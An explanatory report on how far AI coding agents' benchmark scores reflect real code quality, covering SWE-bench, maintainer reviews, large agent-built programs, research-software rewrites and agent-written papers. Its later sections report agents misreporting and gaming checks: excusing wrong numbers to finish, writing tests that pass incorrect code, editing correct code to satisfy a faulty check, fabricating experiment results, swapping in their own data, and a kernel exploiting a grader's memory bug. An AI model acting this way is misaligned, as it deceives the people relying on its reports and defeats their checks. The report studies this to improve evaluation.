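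OpenAI found a second problem, which can raise the agents' scores. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce parts of some issue descriptions or human-written fixes, so they had evidently seen them in training. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the issue didn't specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned the name from the project's release notes. A model that has memorised the human fix may also write code that looks right to a maintainer, so METR's merge rates could overstate how often agents' code would be merged in unfamiliar projects.

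Because of these problems, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but it withdrew that recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. Agents inspected these in depth, and a researcher who reviewed the agents' summaries judged 200 to be broken. A separate team of engineers, with five assigned to each task, judged 249 to be broken.

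The audit found that some tests were too strict and others checked so little that an incomplete solution could pass. The engineers considered weak checking the main flaw in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the review by agents put the figure at 4.1%.

The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only about 70% of the tasks are sound, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least 10% of the benchmark. It may have guessed what the tests required, remembered it, or passed with a partial solution, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

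### Whether the gap is shrinking

METR's data give little evidence on whether agents' code quality is catching up with their test scores. If it is, METR's finding will soon be out of date. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than adjusted merge rates, but the standard error was 5.5, so the true difference could be anything from slightly below zero to about 20 points. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, which excluded GPT-5, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the merge rate rose faster than the test score.

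METR also converted the results into time horizons.

| Model | Patches that passed the tests | 50% horizon by tests | 50% horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

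For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the choice of grader changes the horizon by a factor of about six. METR trusts that the difference is large but does not trust the exact values, because most tasks in the benchmark are of similar length and the estimates extend beyond the data. It draws no conclusion about how fast the two horizons are growing.

*Are LLMs not getting better?*, an Entropic Thoughts blog post about METR's study, went further. It fitted three simple patterns to the five merge rates and tested each by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its result from the others. The average squared error was 0.0129 for a steady rise, 0.0117 for a single jump in late 2024, and 0.0100 for no change. The post concluded that language models hadn't improved at programming for over a year.

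The data can't support so strong a claim. If these errors refer to the merge rates themselves, the typical error was nearly the same whether the prediction assumed a steady rise (about 11 points) or no change (about 10). With only five models, a flat line has an advantage, because a sloping line drawn through four noisy points can miss the fifth badly even when there is a real trend. The author is right that METR's data show no clear rise in merge rates during 2025. But the number of patches that passed the tests rose from 51 to 63 over the same period, so "no improvement at programming" is too broad.

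Commenters on the LessWrong copy of *Are LLMs not getting better?* objected to the choice of models. METR had mixed Anthropic's mid-range Sonnet models with larger ones and stopped before Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which several people considered a clear step up. The author had already responded in the post that people made similar claims throughout 2025, and that nobody had measured merge rates as carefully for the newer models.

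Joel Becker, who co-wrote the METR study, expects such gaps to close quickly. According to The Decoder, he argues that when capabilities double every three to six months, even a tenfold difference doesn't last long. At that rate, the sixfold difference for Claude Sonnet 4.5 would take about 8 to 16 months to make up. Maintainers might then accept models' code for tasks of the length at which Sonnet 4.5 could only pass the tests. The two standards would still differ, because newer models would by then pass tests on longer tasks as well. Becker's argument also depends on the time horizon based on maintainers' decisions growing as fast as the one based on tests, which METR couldn't establish.

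### Maintainers' standards and 2026 models

The closest thing to a follow-up with newer models is *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. It describes a benchmark of 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 maintainers wrote the tasks, spending over 40 hours on each, and set out what they would require before merging a solution.

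Some of these requirements are blockers, meaning that a maintainer would refuse a patch that failed any one of them. A solution that fails a blocker scores zero. One that meets them all gets a score based on the blockers and less important criteria, such as readability. Lu and colleagues also grade the agent's own tests by running them on the unfixed code, where they should fail, because a test that passes there hasn't detected the bug. Grading the tests restores the requirement that METR had waived.

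In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. A solution that fails scores zero and one that passes scores at most 100%, so the share of passing solutions is at least as high as these averages. Opus 4.8 therefore met every blocker in more than half of its attempts on the full set.

Maintainers can draw fine distinctions. One task was to add a function that prints all of a program's warnings and make every existing warning use it. For multi-line warnings, Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line through the new function and printed the rest directly to the same output. The user sees the same text either way, but if someone later changes where the function sends warnings, only the first line of each of these will go to the new place. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so the patch failed.

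Scores have since gone up. LLM Reference's *FrontierCode Main*, which collects published results, lists Claude Opus 5 at 53.4% on the hardest 100 tasks in July and Claude Opus 5.5 at 54.6% in early October. Cognition had revised the benchmark in the meantime, so the jump from 34.3% may not all be due to better models. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that Cognition's public leaderboard has since moved to version 2.0.

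These results suggest that newer models often meet standards that maintainers wrote down in advance. They don't show whether METR's gap has shrunk, because they include no separate score for passing conventional tests. The maintainers' criteria are checked using tests and a language model, so no person reads each patch for problems the criteria don't cover. Cognition also sells a coding agent, and it chose the tasks to be hard. Repeating METR's study on the 2026 models, with golden patches and blind human review, would provide much better evidence.

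### Real pull requests

As part of their normal work, maintainers of real projects now decide whether to merge large numbers of pull requests submitted by agents. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, studied 9,799 agent pull requests that people had reviewed and read 717 closely. Only 35.7% of the rejections clearly resulted from a failure by the agent. Another 31.2% were related to the project's workflow, and the rest had no visible reason.

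Raw rejection rates on GitHub therefore exaggerate how often agents write bad code. This is much less of a problem in METR's study, because its maintainers had no workflow to manage and had to judge the patch itself. Merge rates can also mislead, since a high rate may mean that the code is good or that nobody reviewed it closely. Peralta and colleagues found that maintainers typically merged pull requests from Codex and Cursor with very little discussion, whereas Copilot and Devin more often worked through a reviewer's comments.

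Even a merged patch may not work. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tested 30 agent-written fixes that were meant to make software faster and that maintainers had merged. Eighteen improved the main task they targeted, but nine made no significant difference or slowed it down. Nearly half of the 30 changed the program's behaviour on inputs that their tests never reached. The tests that came with the fixes were little help, since in 17 of 28 cases they also passed on the old, slow code. Speed is hard to judge by reading code, so maintainers may do better with ordinary bugs. But research engineers often claim that their code is faster, and these maintainers had apparently accepted such claims without measuring.

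This weakens the idea that a maintainer's approval is the true standard and that tests only approximate it. A maintainer can spot an awkward design or a misunderstanding of the issue by reading the code, but may not discover that it isn't any faster without running it. METR's maintainers could only read the code, so they may have accepted some patches that a proper benchmark would have ruled out.

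*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compares 33,596 pull requests from five commercial agents with 4,027 from people working on the same projects, and follows the merged changes for 90 days. On several measures of quality and maintenance, the agents differed more from one another than from the people. This fits METR's finding that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had nearly the same test scores but very different code quality. Any single figure for "AI-written code" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which agents wrote it.

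Longer studies of merged code are also hard to interpret. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) argues that conclusions about how well such code lasts depend on how researchers measure it. For example, a line deleted a month after the merge may have been faulty, or the project may have stopped needing it.

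## What inspection of large agent-built programs has found

Maintainers can compare a patch with the code around it, but when agents write a whole program, there may be far more new code than anyone will read. Evidence about the program's quality comes mostly from its makers, from engineers who looked at parts of it, and from what happened when people used it. This section starts with three large projects from the first half of 2026.

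| | C compiler | Web browser | Port of Bun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Anthropic | Cursor | Anthropic, which owns Bun |
| Agents at work at once | 16 | Hundreds | 64 |
| Time | Two weeks | One week | 11 days |
| New code | 100,000 lines | Over a million lines | Over a million lines |
| Reported cost | Just under $20,000 | Trillions of tokens | $165,000 |
| Main check on progress | Compiler tests and an existing compiler | An agent acting as judge | Bun's existing tests |

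### Anthropic's C compiler

A compiler turns a program's source code into instructions that a processor can run. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote one for the C language in nearly 2,000 sessions. The compiler can build a working Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) for three kinds of processor, as well as large programs such as the database PostgreSQL. It also passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. The agents had no internet access, though the model's training data presumably included open-source compilers.

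Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, put most of his effort into the tests and the loop that kept the agents working. He specified some of the design and added checks when he saw the agents make new kinds of mistake. When the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, they got stuck because all 16 kept fixing the same bug and overwriting one another's changes. Carlini solved this by writing a test that compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC, a long-established free compiler, and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the kernel then failed, the fault was in the files Claude's compiler had compiled, so each agent could look for a different bug in different files. Few new programs have such a complete working reference to check against.

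The finished compiler also depends on GCC. On x86 processors, which most PCs use, Linux starts in an old 16-bit mode, and the code for that stage has to fit into 32 kilobytes. Claude's compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes, so GCC compiles that code instead. Carlini's demonstration also used GCC's assembler and linker, the tools that turn a compiler's output into a finished program, because Claude's own were still buggy. He disclosed all of this, and the title of InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026) qualifies the claim. But someone who heard only that the compiler builds Linux would not know that it needs another compiler to do so on a PC.

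Carlini considers the code reasonable but nowhere near what an expert would write. Agents often rewrote functions that already existed in the program, so he assigned one agent to merge duplicates and another to criticise the design. The programs that the compiler produces run slower than GCC's output with all optimisations off. Late in the project, new features and fixes often broke working code. Carlini added automatic checks to block such changes, but he couldn't remove several of the remaining limitations despite trying hard. The program may have become difficult to extend even for the agents that wrote it, but those limitations may also have been the hardest problems to solve.

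Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler tools and the Swift language, reviewed the code. Lattner was generally impressed, according to the software blogger Simon Willison (2026). He also argued that design and stewardship matter more as agents take over implementation.

Carlini released the source code and said Claude would keep pushing changes over the following days. He had built the compiler to test the model's limits, and he warned that it couldn't yet replace a real compiler.

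### Cursor's browser

Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, announced in January 2026 that agents had built a web browser that "kind of works" after a week without human intervention. His post had over six million views, according to *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026).

People had nevertheless designed the system the agents worked in. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin writes that his team at Cursor first thought planning ahead would be too rigid. According to Willison (2026), they ended up with planning agents that created tasks, worker agents that carried them out, and another agent that judged at the end of each cycle whether the project was complete.

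In Conffab's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026), Willison said Google's home page looked mostly correct in the browser, but the buttons had the wrong style, a huge plus icon floated near one of them, and the name on the browser's tab was garbled. He had expected someone to build a browser mostly with AI by 2029, and thought he might have been off by three years. He also said that ready-made tests of whether a browser follows web standards make building one much easier.

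Any user can see these faults, but they don't show whether the browser's million lines of code are well organised, or how many of those lines it needs. The number of lines is a poor measure of what agents have achieved. In *An AI Odyssey, Part 4*, a programmer who uses Codex describes getting it to shorten one piece of code by more than half without changing what the code did.

Lin put the code on GitHub as FastRender and discussed it in an interview, *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026). Lin describes the project as research into how far agents can go, so the browser is best judged as an experiment rather than a rival to Chrome.

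### The port of Bun from Zig to Rust

Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a browser, and other software, including Claude Code, depends on it. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, originally wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory themselves. Mistakes in managing memory caused many of Bun's crashes and memory leaks. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes before a program can run.

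*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents translated 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used an early version of its model Claude Fable 5 for much of the work.

Before the agents wrote any code, Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common patterns from Zig into Rust, and Claude wrote the results up as a guide. Other agents worked out how long the program needed each piece of memory, and Sumner read over their conclusions. He tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. Two minutes into the full run, agents began discarding one another's unfinished work, so he banned the commands responsible. He monitored the agents for most of the 11 days, and when something went wrong he usually changed their instructions instead of fixing the code by hand.

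None of the translated code worked at first. Once the agents had sorted out how its parts depended on each other, about 16,000 compiler errors appeared, which the agents fixed overnight. They then spent several days getting Bun's tests to pass. Those tests contain about a million checks, and because Sumner's team had written them in TypeScript, the same tests worked on both the Zig and Rust versions.

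In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely puts the cost of the rewrite at $165,000 at the prices Anthropic charges customers. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year, but also says his team would never have attempted it by hand. Gergely quotes the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto, who called the price "an incredible deal" but added that Fable is best at focused tasks with a clear measure of success. Gergely says anyone repeating the project would need an extremely thorough set of tests and a motivated engineer who knows the code very well.

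Sumner asked for code that looked like a direct translation so that his team could still maintain it. But a direct translation from Zig tends to need many blocks marked `unsafe`, where Rust's compiler can't guarantee that the program uses memory correctly, so the mistakes that motivated the port can still happen there. *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, an outside analysis of the project's history, counts 1,009,257 lines of Rust and describes a campaign to remove unsafe blocks, with changes that the team merged in 27 batches on 12 and 13 May. Sumner planned to remove more after releasing version 1.4.

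By 19 July, the Rust version of Bun was running inside Claude Code. Willison (2026) found it there and concluded that millions of devices were using it, although Bun itself had released it only as a test version. This is much better evidence of reliability than a demonstration, because Anthropic would quickly have noticed if its main coding product had started crashing. It doesn't show how easily Sumner's team can work on the new code, which will take longer to find out.

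### Eight pieces of research software

A scientific program can run perfectly and still give a wrong answer, which is harder to notice than a crash. *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI*, by Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues, collects eight accounts from people who used agents to repair, speed up or rewrite research software, mostly in biology. OpenAI and academic partners produced the report together, and OpenAI employees wrote or co-wrote three of the accounts. Li and colleagues chose finished projects and didn't check every result independently, so we can't use the report to estimate how often such projects fail.

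One group rewrote STAR, a program that finds where fragments of RNA sequence, called reads, belong in a genome. STAR has more than 20,000 lines of C and C++, and many laboratories still depend on it, but its active development seems to have ended. On 10,000 reads from yeast, the new version, rustar-aligner, agreed with STAR on 99.815% of single-end reads and 99.883% of paired-end reads. These figures exclude cases in which STAR chooses at random between equally good positions.

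Li and colleagues count two programs as agreeing on a read if their outputs match on five items, such as the read's position and the reported confidence in that position. When they ran rustar-aligner inside a full analysis workflow, they found errors outside those five items. One doubled the reported average quality of the reads. Another dropped information that a later program needed to estimate how active each gene was. A laboratory that relied only on the 99.8% figure could have got worse results without knowing why.

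The agents had also got stuck at about 90% agreement. Several bugs overlapped, so fixing any one of them made the test results worse, and the agents kept undoing their own correct changes. The group got past this by letting the agents add debugging messages to STAR and follow individual reads through both programs. It also had to let the results get worse for a while. This is an important exception to Greenblatt's argument that tests that are easy to run let agents complete a long job by repeatedly fixing their mistakes, because requiring the test score to rise at every step can prevent the right fix.

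Another project, RustQC, combined 15 quality-control tools for RNA data into one program. On a dataset of 186 million reads, it took 14 minutes 54 seconds, while the original tools took 15 hours 34 minutes in total. RustQC would therefore be 63 times faster than running the original tools one after another, but about 39 times faster than running them all at the same time, since the slowest took about 9 hours 45 minutes on its own. Most of the gain came from a better design, since the old tools repeatedly read the same data and together moved 2.5 terabytes to and from disk, compared with 0.1 terabytes for RustQC.

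Philip Ewels, who led the project, compared the code's output with that of the original tools on real data from several organisms. He didn't read the code line by line. The agents wrote the initial version in days, but getting its output to match took another month.

### Errors that the agents did not recognise

Ewels found that the agents usually noticed when their numbers differed from the original ones, but often called the differences "scientifically valid" or "acceptable" so that they could finish. This made the agents' assessments of their own work useless as a test of correctness.

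Other errors were harder to see. A group rewriting bayesm, a package of statistical models used in marketing research, had GPT-5.2 port the existing functions to Rust. This took less than five hours of an engineer's time, and the port met its accuracy targets and ran at least twice as fast. The group then had agents add new methods, which contained serious mistakes.

One of them was a sampler, an algorithm that explores plausible values of a model's parameters in steps. Let v_i be the variance of parameter i, which measures how widely its plausible values spread. With an overall step size ε, the sampler should scale its steps by

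ε × v_i

but the agents' code used

ε / v_i

so it took small steps where it needed large ones. The mistake was invisible when every parameter had the same variance v. All the steps were then wrong by the same factor, v², and the sampler automatically adjusted ε to compensate. The group's first test used parameters with similar variances, and the sampler passed. In another model, one parameter's values spread about nine times as widely as the others. The sampler hardly moved along it and never converged on an answer.

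The group found a separate bug only with simulation-based calibration. This test picks a true value, generates artificial data from it, runs the sampler, and records where the true value ranks among the sampled ones. Over hundreds of repetitions, every rank should be equally common. The ranks were lopsided, although the averages the group had compared earlier looked fine.

In another addition, called HART, the agents replaced a rule that adjusted to each coefficient with a single constant. The predictions still had a correlation of 0.991 with the original program's, but 11 of the 14 coefficients differed by more than the group allowed. A researcher using those coefficients to learn what influenced customers' choices could have drawn the wrong conclusion.

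Agents on other projects also took shortcuts that looked like finished work. When James Ferguson used Claude Code to write a data-compression library, it repeatedly substituted simpler, incorrect methods and wrote tests that passed anyway. He caught the substitutions by reading the code after each round. In a project that inserted known mutations into genetic data, the agents mishandled overlapping mutations and produced genomes that looked plausible but were wrong. Later, one of that project's checks gave a false alarm, and the agents changed the correct program to satisfy the faulty check.

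In one of the eight projects, agents did well with almost no human help after the first instruction. They made a program that simulates DNA data run about 31% faster. Its output had to stay byte-for-byte identical, so any difference counted as an error.

Several of these programs now have long-term maintainers. The maintainers of MHCflurry, a model used in cancer research, and cyvcf2, a library for genetic data, merged and released the agents' work. The scverse community took over rustar-aligner, and more maintainers have joined it. FastQC's developer didn't want a Rust version to replace his Java program, so Ewels added the improvements to the Java code and got the same threefold speed-up. In *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI* (2026), OpenAI warns that easy rewrites could otherwise divide users among many similar programs that nobody checks properly.

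### The World Bank's hiring test

Economists at the World Bank gave agents the test they use to hire research assistants, and the agents scored between 77% and 81% (Singh, Reyes Retana Torre and Jones, 2026, *AI is writing more research code*). When the economists read the code, they found it complex and couldn't tell why the agents had made particular analytical decisions.

Economists make many choices that change a result without causing an error. Suppose two records in a household survey have the same identification number. An agent might delete the second, and the program will run normally. The deletion may be right if someone entered the same household twice, but wrong if two households received the same number by accident. Unless the agent explains its choice, a reader has to reconstruct it from the data.

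Singh and colleagues also cite a benchmark of statistical tasks in economics. Agents that could run and revise their own code got 97% of the answers right, up from 79%, but in every remaining failure the code ran and returned wrong numbers. Running code helps agents find mistakes with visible symptoms, so most of the remaining mistakes have no visible symptoms.

People make such mistakes too. Singh and colleagues cite an audit of 110 articles from top journals in economics and political science. The auditors could reproduce the results of 85% of the articles, but found substantive mistakes in the code for 26 of them. Agents' silent errors may therefore be no more common than researchers' errors, but agents can produce far more code for someone to check.

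### Wrong results and costly changes

Some defects in these projects already make a program's output wrong, while others only make the program harder to understand or change. The table separates these effects.

| Defect | Example | Effect on results | Effect on later work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicated functions | C compiler | None at first | Someone has to fix each copy |
| Unneeded code | MHCflurry | Sometimes adds bugs | More to read and test |
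| Reliance on another program | C compiler's use of GCC | None while GCC is present | Hard to remove or replace |
| Simplified method | HART | Wrong coefficients | Small, once someone finds it |
| Unhandled special case | Overlapping mutations | Wrong data | Small, once someone finds it |
| Unexplained choice | World Bank test | Unknown | Someone has to work out the reason |

Oversimplified methods were the most consistent problem in the research software. They appeared in projects with different models and subjects, even where the agents could compare their work with an existing program. Unneeded code also appeared repeatedly. In the MHCflurry project, agents' reviews of each other's work sometimes made the program larger, which introduced more bugs.

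Not all of the programs sprawled. The agents that sped up the DNA simulator made only small local edits, and the agents in ProgramBench wrote programs much shorter than the originals. Bun's port kept the structure people had given the Zig version. Duplication was clearest in the C compiler, where 16 agents worked in parallel and each new session began without memory of the earlier ones. Under those conditions, an agent can easily write a function that another agent has already written, so some duplication may come from how people organise agents rather than how well the model writes code.

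One kind of harm can also turn into the other over time. If a program contains two copies of a formula and someone corrects only one, the results may become wrong months after the program passed all its tests. Comparing outputs with a trusted program can reveal a wrong formula, but not a second copy that is still correct. Someone has to read the code or try to change it to find the duplicate.

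## Whether an agent's report matches its code and data

In a paper about how compilers optimise programs, Claude Code reported testing its findings on 87 benchmark programs, but the files it left behind supported results for only 20. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the mismatch by inspecting the code and outputs. They note in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* that it isn't obvious from Claude Code's paper alone.

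Most readers never open a paper's artifacts, which are the code, data, logs and result files behind it. That is riskier with an agent's paper than with most, because the same model ran the experiment and wrote the report, often with nobody watching either step.

### How a paper can differ from its artifacts

The worst case is an invented result. In another paper from the same study, Kimi Code, a coding agent from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, wrote benchmark figures into its program as constants and produced the results of each "run" by drawing random numbers around them. It ran no experiment, and the published results matched the constants almost exactly.

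An agent may also describe a method that its code doesn't implement, or list rival methods that it never ran. The reported numbers can then be real results, but from a different experiment than the one described.

Another problem is leaked test data. Machine-learning researchers train a model on one part of their data and test it on another. If test examples end up in the training data, the model can score well by remembering the answers. The paper will still describe a proper split, so the leak is visible only in the code.

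Results also mislead when someone picks the measure or the method after seeing the scores. Suppose an agent tries k methods that are all equally good, each with a true accuracy of p, on a test set of n examples. Luck alone spreads their scores with a standard error of

s = √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 70% and n = 1,000, s is about 1.4 percentage points. The best of 20 such methods will on average land about 1.87 standard errors above the truth, at 72.7%. An agent that reports only this one has "found" an improvement of almost three points that doesn't exist. (This assumes the methods make independent errors. On a shared test set they tend to fail on the same examples, so the real inflation is usually smaller.)

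Finally, a paper can match its code and data perfectly and still present the result of a weak, or underpowered, experiment as a finding. Suppose a model's score varies by about one point depending on the random numbers that start its training. If an agent trains the old and new versions once each, a change that has no effect will still appear to raise the score by at least a point about 24% of the time.

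### The 117-paper study

Zhang and Wang's team at Cornell University had Claude Code (running Opus 4.6), Codex (GPT-5.4) and Kimi Code (K2.5) write computer-science papers. Each agent received only the name of a field, such as computer vision or operating system design, and had to find an idea, plan and run the experiments, and write and revise the paper. Each agent made three attempts in each of 13 fields, producing 39 papers. The whole set cost about $1,000.

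The scaffold was minimal but included short guidelines for each stage. These required every number in the paper to match the result files and explicitly forbade made-up results.

Each paper then went through three kinds of review. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an automated tool, read only the text and scored it on the ICLR conference's 0–10 scale. Next, all three agents reviewed every paper with read-only access to the artifacts and instructions to check the numbers against them. Finally, two of the study's authors inspected each paper along with its artifacts and reviews. They focused on whether results and references were genuine, because that is easier to settle than whether an idea is new.

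| | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score from the text alone | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Fall in the artifact-aware review | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.86 |
| Paper doesn't match its artifacts | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Fake or wrong references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Underpowered experiments | 25.6% | 41.0% | 82.1% |
| Experiments depart from the plan | 17.9% | 20.5% | 33.3% |

(The study's introduction gives 72% as Kimi Code's rate of departing from its plan. The detailed results show that this is its rate of faulty references.)

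The text-only review made the agents look good. Claude Code's average score fell between those of 100 human papers that ICLR 2025 had rejected (5.34) and 100 that it had accepted (5.59). But the tool's scores are a poor guide to which papers are good. Its averages for the two human groups were only 0.25 points apart, while those of ICLR's human reviewers were 1.52 apart. Zhang and Wang's team also used the tool's comments to infer which papers it recommended, and counted 41% of Claude Code's papers and 52% of the rejected human papers.

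Acceptance in the artifact-aware review required a score of 8, and no paper averaged more than 6. Zhang and colleagues conclude that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a leading conference.

I would not put much weight on the exact size of the falls, though.

The two reviews used different reviewers as well as different evidence, and the study includes no scores from the same agents without the artifacts. The reviewing agents also disagreed widely. Codex gave an average score of 2.89 and Kimi Code gave 5.69, a difference more than three times as large as any of the drops in score between the two reviews. The score for Claude Code's papers dropped as much as the score for Kimi Code's, although far fewer of Claude Code's papers had mismatches.

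The artifact-aware reviews were uneven. One Kimi Code paper on privacy scored 5.30 on its text, but all three reviewers who saw its artifacts gave it zero. Claude Code's compiler paper dropped only from 5.60 to 5.33 despite its 67 missing benchmarks.

The human inspection is more informative, but its categories are broad. A mismatch could be an invented result, or a setting in the text that differed from the one in the code. A faulty reference could be a paper that doesn't exist or a real one with the wrong details. So the 77% doesn't mean Kimi Code made up the results of 77% of its papers. The samples are also small. Codex's 5% is two papers out of 39, so its true rate could plausibly be as high as 17%. Even so, chance is unlikely to explain the gap between Codex's two papers and Claude Code's twelve.

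The agents' habits explain some of the differences. Kimi Code planned the most experiments, 13.2 per attempt, but took the least time, an average of 4.1 hours per project. Claude Code planned 10.6 and took 13 hours. Codex planned 5.7 and often described its papers as pilot or feasibility studies. One paper tested a single model on a single set of small images. Codex rarely misreported what it had done, but it often hadn't done enough to support a general conclusion.

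The guidelines may have contributed to this last problem, because they required agents to use "a fixed random seed" (one starting point for the random numbers), while the inspectors could count a single seed as a sign of an underpowered experiment. When Codex used much more powerful machines to repeat the eight fields that need GPUs, its average artifact-aware score fell from 4.50 to 4.26.

### Earlier tests of automated research

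People who tested older systems had found similar problems. Sakana AI announced the first version of its AI Scientist in 2024 as a way to automate the whole research process for about $15 a paper. When Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) tested it independently in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist*, coding errors caused 42% of its experiments to fail, and some of its papers contained made-up numbers. In the same year, Chen, Xiong and colleagues published *MLR-Bench*, a set of 201 open-ended research tasks, and reported that coding agents produced fabricated or invalid results in about 80% of cases.

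Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, used controlled experiments to look for the causes. They tested the second version of the AI Scientist and another open-source system, Agent Laboratory, on a task they invented so that the models couldn't have seen it in training. The systems had to build a program that learns a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting rows of coloured shapes, such as "exactly three triangles, and the fourth shape is red".

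To detect leaks, they secretly reversed a share q of the answers in the test data. A program that has learned the rule perfectly will then get exactly those examples "wrong", so on the full test set its accuracy should be

1 − q

With 30% of the answers reversed, a legitimate score can't be much above 70%. The AI Scientist exceeded that limit in five of its 20 runs, and reported 100% in three of them. The code showed that it had replaced the data it was given with a smaller sample or with data it had generated itself, rather than training on the test data. Its papers sometimes didn't mention this. Agent Laboratory also generated its own data in one run, but reported 66% where the limit was 70%. That score doesn't look suspicious, so only the code or logs could have revealed the substitution.

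Another experiment tested how the systems choose which result to report. Luo and colleagues took five candidate projects, ranked from best to worst on every measure, and then swapped the test scores so that the worst project had the best score. The swap should not have affected the choice, because researchers are supposed to look at test scores only after choosing. The AI Scientist never picked the worst project before the swap, but picked it 49% of the time afterwards. For Agent Laboratory, the figure rose from 1% to 10%. Both systems give the test scores to the component that ranks projects, so their designers could fix much of the problem by withholding those scores.

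Some odd choices were not self-serving. When the task description listed two equally valid measures, Agent Laboratory's choice depended mostly on which came first, even when the other would have made its results look better. It also usually picked the first four benchmarks on a list of 20. The AI Scientist favored easy benchmarks, but only when the list included the best known scores. With those scores, 47% of its choices came from the easiest of five groups, compared with 18% without them.

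Luo and colleagues then measured how much logs and code help a reviewer. They gave a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, projects, half of which contained a given problem. When it saw only the paper, the model was right 51.4% of the time, close to chance, and adding the logs and code raised this to 74.0%. Accuracy rose most for leaked test data, from 45.5% to 80.0%, but the team had planted many of those leaks by hand, and natural ones may be harder or easier to find.

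This is a real improvement, but the test is still not reliable. With the artifacts, the model caught 78.3% of the problems and wrongly flagged 30.0% of the sound projects. If one project in ten had a problem, fewer than a quarter of the model's warnings would be correct. A newer model might do better. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require the full logs and code for AI-generated papers.

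### Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer

Comparing a paper with its result files won't catch errors in the files themselves. In February 2025, Sakana announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models to write faster kernels, the small programs that do the calculations on a GPU. According to Import AI (2025), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, Sakana claimed that some kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than those in PyTorch, a standard machine learning library.

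The system wrote many versions of each kernel and kept the best ones. An automated grader checked that a new kernel gave the same output as PyTorch's, and then calculated

speed-up = PyTorch's time / new kernel's time

A kernel that skips the calculation takes almost no time, so it gets a very large speed-up if it passes the check. *KernelBench v0.1*, the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's update to a benchmark of such tasks, describes one way this can happen. Suppose the grader runs PyTorch's version first, which leaves the correct answer in the GPU's memory. The new kernel then gets the same block of memory for its output but writes nothing to it. The grader reads PyTorch's answer from that block and passes the kernel. If PyTorch took 2 milliseconds and the empty kernel took 0.02, the grader records a speed-up of 100.

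Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model* reports that a user soon found Sakana's system made things three times slower rather than faster. Lucas Beyer, a researcher at OpenAI, attributed the error to a subtle bug in Sakana's original code.

Sakana accepted the criticism in a statement that now precedes the original story in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*. The company said the system had found a "memory exploit" in the evaluation code that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases, as well as other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. Sakana apologized to readers for its oversight and said it had closed many of the loopholes and would revise its paper and results.

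The system searched for code that scored well, the grader recorded the scores, and people at Sakana published them. The mistake could occur without anyone knowingly writing something false. The reported speed-ups may have matched the logs exactly. Someone had to read the kernels or time them independently to find the mistake.

Simple arithmetic can also expose an impossible result. A kernel that doubles every number in a one-gigabyte array has to read a gigabyte and write a gigabyte. On a GPU that moves 1,000 gigabytes a second, this takes at least 2 milliseconds, so a measured time of 0.02 milliseconds must be wrong. This check won't catch a program that produces the right answer at a believable speed without any help from the new kernel. The Stanford team has also seen models do this, either by writing a real kernel and never calling it or by handing the work to an existing library.

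### Greenblatt's claim that agents oversell their work

Ryan Greenblatt argues that agents can do months' worth of engineering when the work is easy to check. But in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, he writes that they oversell results, play down problems, and stop early while claiming to have finished. He sees this mostly on tasks that are large, difficult, or hard to check with a program. His evidence comes mainly from Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

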